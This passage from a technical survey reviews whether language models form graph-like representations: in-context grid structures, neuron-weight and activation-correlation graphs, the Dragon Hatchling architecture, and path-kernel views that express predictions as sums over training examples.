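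Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring. The usual weekly ring remained in the first two directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Mixing fits this result too, because adding a neighbour's vector would leave the original arrangement largely in place.

However, previous-token heads work from the start of a text, while the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Because Park and colleagues never averaged over more than 50 tokens, averaging more occurrences can't explain the delay beyond that point. The simple model also copies vectors unchanged, which no single head can do.

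The explanation for the grid's shape is also disputed. Its outer parts looked compressed, which Park and colleagues attributed to how often the walk visits each word. A walk on this grid visits an inner word twice as often as a corner word. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) argues that frequency affects the shape less directly, because attention gives more weight to frequent words and the vectors therefore reflect a reweighted version of the graph.

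It is harder to tell whether the model uses the grid. In a preliminary experiment, Park and colleagues changed the vectors along the directions of the plot, which affected the model's predictions. Those directions may also carry information about individual words, so the effect may not come from the grid's shape. Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* also tests the effect of removing the directions that contain the grid. These directions can differ between random walks, even with the same words in the same places, which complicates such tests.

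*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes evidence that induction circuits and a gradual updating of beliefs about the graph both contribute. Lepori and colleagues, cited in the induction-circuit study, found that models struggle to use such grids for other spatial questions. Similar arrangements appear in transformers trained to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that these transformers' vectors match the layout of the maze more closely as the context grows, although training did not directly reward this.

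A task that copying can't easily solve would separate the explanations better. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses a walk over hidden nodes that each stand for several words, and shows the model a random word from the current node at each step. With four words per node, a single move could appear as any of 16 word pairs. A model that only repeated pairs it had seen would miss many valid moves, while one that had inferred the hidden graph could also predict pairs it hadn't seen.

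## Can a trained network be read as a graph over its neurons or its training examples?

Both graphs exist for any trained network, but neither is unique. A graph over neurons changes with the coordinates and the definition of an edge, although some of its hubs strongly affect the model's performance. A graph over training examples can account exactly for a model's predictions, but it describes the training run, and the finished weights alone are not enough to reconstruct it.

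### Groups of neurons in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, joined neurons in adjacent layers by edges equal to the absolute values of the weights between them. They then measured how well the graph divides into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, using the normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The numerator is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and the denominator is the sum of its neurons' degrees. A low value means that neurons connect mainly to others in their own group.

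Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. Weights of 0.9 connect the first input to the first output and the second input to the second output, and the other two weights are 0.1. Grouping each input with the output it connects to most strongly gives an n-cut of 0.2. If both 0.9 weights connect to the first input instead, the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1.05. Both networks have the same four weights, so the difference comes only from how they are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

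Their first networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified small images of digits or clothing. With 12 groups, the n-cut was 10.2 to 10.4 before training, close to the 11 that a random division would give. Training lowered it in almost every condition, but the comparison with shuffled copies was less consistent. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Penalties on large weights lowered the n-cut before pruning but made the networks less clusterable relative to those copies.

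Six larger networks trained on ImageNet were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but mid-sized networks trained on the simpler CIFAR-10 images usually were not. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already found such differences between datasets, using 320 shuffled copies per network. Every network trained on clothing images was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies, compared with two thirds of those trained on digits and one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10. The paper still describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

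To find out where the groups of neurons come from, Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images had the same label, so either image was enough to determine the answer. In the other, the answer was the sum of the two labels modulo 10, so a network could benefit from processing the images separately and then combining the results. Networks trained on the second version were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, though not in absolute terms. This modestly supports the idea that independent subtasks produce groups of neurons.

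These experiments used image classifiers without attention. In a transformer, if we ignore normalisation, the direct connection from a feed-forward neuron with value $w_p$ to a neuron in a later layer with key $k_q$ has weight $k_q^\top w_p$. These connections link every pair of feed-forward layers, not only adjacent ones. Attention adds routes through other tokens, and these routes change with the text.

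### Correlated activations

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) build a graph from activity instead. They run a text through a model, record every coordinate of one layer's hidden state at each token, and weight the edge between two coordinates by their Pearson correlation. The nodes are coordinates of the residual stream, 768 per layer in GPT-2, rather than feed-forward neurons. Reordering the recorded vectors would not change the correlations, although the paper describes them as temporal.

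The researchers then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to predict the model's perplexity on a text from the text's graph. For each model, they used about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and tested the probe on a fifth of them. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained on the test texts.

| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, nonlinear probe | Graph, linear probe | Graph, nonlinear probe |
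|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

With only the strongest 1% of the edges, $R^2$ was still above 0.6. Zheng and colleagues calculate the graph from the activations, so it can't contain information that the full record of activations lacks. Their conclusion that the graph contains much richer information than the activations can therefore hold only when the graph is compared with a summary of them, such as the average activation. That average is the baseline for predicting the release years of artworks and the locations of places, where the gap was smaller. For GPT-2 and nonlinear probes, $R^2$ was 0.54 with the graph and 0.34 with the baseline for release years, and 0.65 and 0.57 for locations.

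A GPT-2 graph also gives a probe 589,824 inputs, compared with 768 from an average activation vector. A baseline that included how much each coordinate varies within a text would show more clearly whether the links between coordinates matter. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the result depends on training.

A second experiment tested the hubs, the coordinates with the highest total edge weight. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were hubs in every text. The researchers then set 1% of the coordinates in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while zeroing those with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8%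 in the largest.

If these drops are relative to the original score, a model that started at 80% would end at 24% after the largest drop, about what guessing among four options would give. Larger models may therefore have lost more only because they started higher. The hubs are clearly important, but setting a coordinate to zero removes its value as well as its correlations, and it changes the normalisation of all the other coordinates. Shuffling a hub's values among the tokens would test the correlations themselves, because it would preserve the average and spread of those values.

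### The same function with a different graph

Two networks that compute the same function can have different neuron graphs. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its effect on the rest of the network does not change. In a chain of one input, one such neuron and one output, with both weights equal to 1, the n-cut is 1.33 whether we group the neuron with the input or with the output. If we rescale the weights to 10 and 0.1, the best division groups the neuron with the input, and if we rescale them to 0.1 and 10, it groups the neuron with the output.

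Correlations avoid this problem because they don't depend on scale, but they do depend on rotation. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both variances are 2.5 and the correlation is 0.6, which adds an edge to the graph. For any one text, we can also choose a rotation that removes every correlation. Rotating the residual stream need not change the model's function (see the opening section), so the function alone does not determine Zheng and colleagues' graph. Feed-forward activations would be a safer choice of nodes, because they can't be freely rotated without changing the function, and positive rescaling preserves their correlations.

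However, the coordinates that training produces need not be arbitrary. If they were, removing the hubs should do no more damage than removing random coordinates. If they are not, one possible reason is that AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, scales each weight's update separately, so rotating the coordinates can change its updates.

The choice of coordinates is even less constrained inside an attention head. Without rotary position encoding, we can replace $W_Q$ by $BW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(B^{-1})^\top W_K$ for any invertible matrix $B$ without changing $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The value and output matrices allow a similar change. *Accelerating Attention with Basis Decomposition* (2025) rewrites the attention layers of the language model DeepSeek-V2-Lite in a different basis and describes the method as lossless. Such a rewriting would change a graph over a head's internal coordinates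 without changing $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$.

A neuron can also serve several features at once. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 and never occur together. A network can transmit both through two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1=\phi(a+b),\qquad h_2=\phi(a-b),\qquad a'=h_2,\qquad b'=h_1-h_2.$$

If $a=1$, both neurons are 1, so $a'=1$ and $b'=0$. If $b=1$, only $h_1$ is 1, so $a'=0$ and $b'=1$. The network keeps the features separate, yet its weight graph joins $a$ to $b'$ through both neurons. The two contributions cancel, but the graph doesn't show this because it uses absolute values. Even with signs, no division of the neurons into groups would separate the features. Some coordinates of trained models also have broad effects. Zheng and colleagues call one in Qwen2.5-0.5B a "STEM neuron" because changing it altered 3.57 times as many outputs for science and engineering questions as for social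 science questions, but it affected both.

Finally, an ordinary edge multiplies a signal by a fixed weight, whereas attention multiplies signals by each other. If $z=xy$, the effect of $y$ on $z$ is zero when $x=0$ and doubles when $x$ goes from 1 to 2. No fixed edge from $y$ to $z$ can represent this, because the relation involves three quantities.

### Dragon Hatchling

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, designed a language model called BDH around this problem. Its neurons are nodes, and its learned parameters are fixed graphs between them. Another set of edge strengths, $\sigma$, changes as the model reads. When two neurons' signals are multiplied, the product goes into the edge that joins them, so every operation involves only a pair of neurons and their edge.

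Each neuron has two activations that are never negative, $x$ and $y$. One layer works in four steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The activations $x$ pass along the current edges $\sigma$ |
| 2 | The edge between two neurons grows by the product of one's $y$ and the other's $x$ |
| 3 | The signals from step 1 pass through a fixed graph and a threshold, and multiplying by $x$ gives the new $y$ |
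| 4 | The new $y$ passes through another fixed graph and a threshold, which updates $x$ |

For example, if $y$ is 0.5 at one neuron and $x$ is 0.8 at another, their edge grows by 0.4. If $x$ is later 1 at the second neuron, the first receives a signal of 0.4 through that edge. Leaving out the gradual decay of the edges, the signals that the neurons receive at token $t$ are

$$\sigma_{t-1}x_t=\sum_{\tau<t}(x_\tau^\top x_t)\,y_\tau.$$

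This is attention without a softmax. Each earlier token contributes its $y$, weighted by the similarity between its $x$ and the current token's $x$. A model can therefore carry out a form of attention using only neurons and edges.

Kosowski and colleagues trained a more practical version, BDH-GPU. It stores three matrices, $E$, $D_x$ and $D_y$, and the products $D_xE$ and $D_yE$ give the fixed graphs. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, so each product has over a billion entries, but its rank is at most 256, so training does not set the edges independently. The changing edges can join any two neurons, so the model does not learn which pairs to connect. BDH-GPU matches the graph model exactly except for the placement of layer normalisations, and the models generally fail to train without any layer normalisation.

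In the developers' tests, BDH-GPU performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers with the same training data and number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. On a translation task, a variant with extra gating matched the transformer at every size. The developers also report that about 5% of the neurons are active at a time, that particular edges strengthen when a text mentions particular concepts, and that the neuron graph is highly modular.

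These measurements all come from Pathway, the company that developed the model. Other researchers could check the performance by training models from the published code. Checking the modularity also requires a suitable control, and a random product of the same rank as $D_xE$ would be fairer than a shuffled copy, because shuffling the entries would destroy the low rank. Even if all the results hold, they concern a new architecture and don't establish that the neurons of an ordinary transformer form a similar graph.

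### Predictions as sums over training examples

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) relates a model's predictions to its training examples. A kernel machine stores examples and compares each one with a new input using a similarity function, called the kernel. Its prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities.

Let $y(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and let $L_i'$ be the derivative of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to the output for that example. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights according to $dw/dt=-\sum_iL_i'\,\nabla_wy(x_i)$. By the chain rule, the output for any other input $x$ changes at the rate

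$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt}=-\sum_iL_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\nabla_wy(x)\cdot\nabla_wy(x_i).$$

Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same change of weights affects both outputs in the same way. Adding up the changes over training gives

$$y(x)=y_0(x)+\sum_ia_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,x_i)=\int K_t(x,x_i)\,dt,\qquad a_i=-\frac{\int L_i'K_t\,dt}{\int K_t\,dt}.$$

Here $y_0$ is the untrained model and $K$ is the path kernel. The corresponding graph has an edge between the new input and each training example. This works for any architecture trained this way, and unlike the autoencoders that store training images as attractors, it doesn't require running the model repeatedly.

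In a linear model, $y(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $x$, so the similarity between $x$ and a training example $x_i$ is $x\cdot x_i$ throughout training. Integrating this similarity over training multiplies it by the length of training, and the coefficient cancels that factor. Suppose the examples are $(1,0)$ with target 2 and $(0,1)$ with target −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the weights start at zero. The accumulated errors are 2 and −1, and the final weights are the sum of the training inputs weighted by these errors, $2\cdot(1,0)-1\cdot(0,1)=(2,-1)$. For the input $(3,1)$, the dot products with the two examples are 3 and 1, so the prediction is $2\cdot3-1\cdot1=5$.

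### Similarities that depend on the training run

For a nonlinear model, the gradients change during training, and the coefficients can depend on the new input. Suppose the error on an example is 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second, each lasting one unit of time. Its similarity to three inputs changes as follows:

| Input | Similarity in the first half | In the second half | Total similarity | Contribution to the output |
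|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |

P and Q have the same total similarity to the example, but the example contributes five times as much to P as to Q. Under the path kernel, R has no edge to the example, although training on the example changed R's output by 0.8.

In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are the same for every input. Domingos acknowledges this difference, and *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) reports that it is still under discussion whether such models form a broader class than kernel machines. Domingos also gives a version that moves the errors into the similarity, so that every coefficient is −1. That version handles R correctly, but its edges measure how much an example changed a prediction rather than how alike two inputs are.

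These edges depend on the training run, so the final weights alone don't determine any of them. If a second model started with the first one's final weights and had nothing left to learn, it would make the same predictions, but its whole output would come from $y_0$, with no contribution from any training example.

This also weakens Domingos's conclusion that deep networks do not discover new representations but rely on predefined features, namely the gradients. The formula for the gradients is fixed in advance, but their values depend on the weights, which training changes, so the kernel can itself contain learned representations.

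### Checks on transformers

The original theorem assumes infinitely small steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes this assumption by following the straight line $w_s(t)$ between the weights before and after each step:

$$y_{s+1}(x)-y_s(x)=\int_0^1\nabla_wy_{w_s(t)}(x)\cdot(w_{s+1}-w_s)\,dt.$$

The weight change $w_{s+1}-w_s$ is a sum of training gradients, so each example again contributes a share. The equation is the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for any smooth enough model, so reproducing a model's output this way confirms that the calculation is accurate but is not evidence that the model compares inputs with stored examples.

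In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the formula to AdamW, which also carries gradients over from earlier steps and shrinks the weights slightly at each step. They tested it on a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Evaluating the integral at 10 points per step reproduced 74.8% of the model's predictions, and 100 points reproduced all of them. For two image classifiers, 10 points were enough to reproduce over 99%.

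In the resulting graph, after the model had memorised its training data, the influence of one sum on another rose and fell regularly with the difference between their answers. The shrinking of the weights also contributed to the output, and late in training it had more influence than the examples did. The graph has no edge linking this part of the output to any example.

The same team tested EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. They had 37 checkpoints but not the full training history, so they simulated one update at each checkpoint with a new batch of text. The average change in loss on an unseen batch was $-6.05\times10^{-4}$, and the formula reproduced it with an average error of $4.46\times10^{-8}$. The calculation is therefore feasible and accurate for single steps of a fairly large model. It does not connect EuroLLM's predictions to the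 texts that trained it, because the team simulated the updates and summed the gradients over all the texts in a batch.

Eichin and colleagues also used image classifiers to test whether the edges predict the effect of retraining without some of the examples. Their scores did about as well as TracIn, an older method that also compares gradients, and slightly worse than TRAK, but none of the methods did well. An exact sum over one training run doesn't necessarily predict the result of another, because removing an example changes the later weights, which changes the gradients of every other example.
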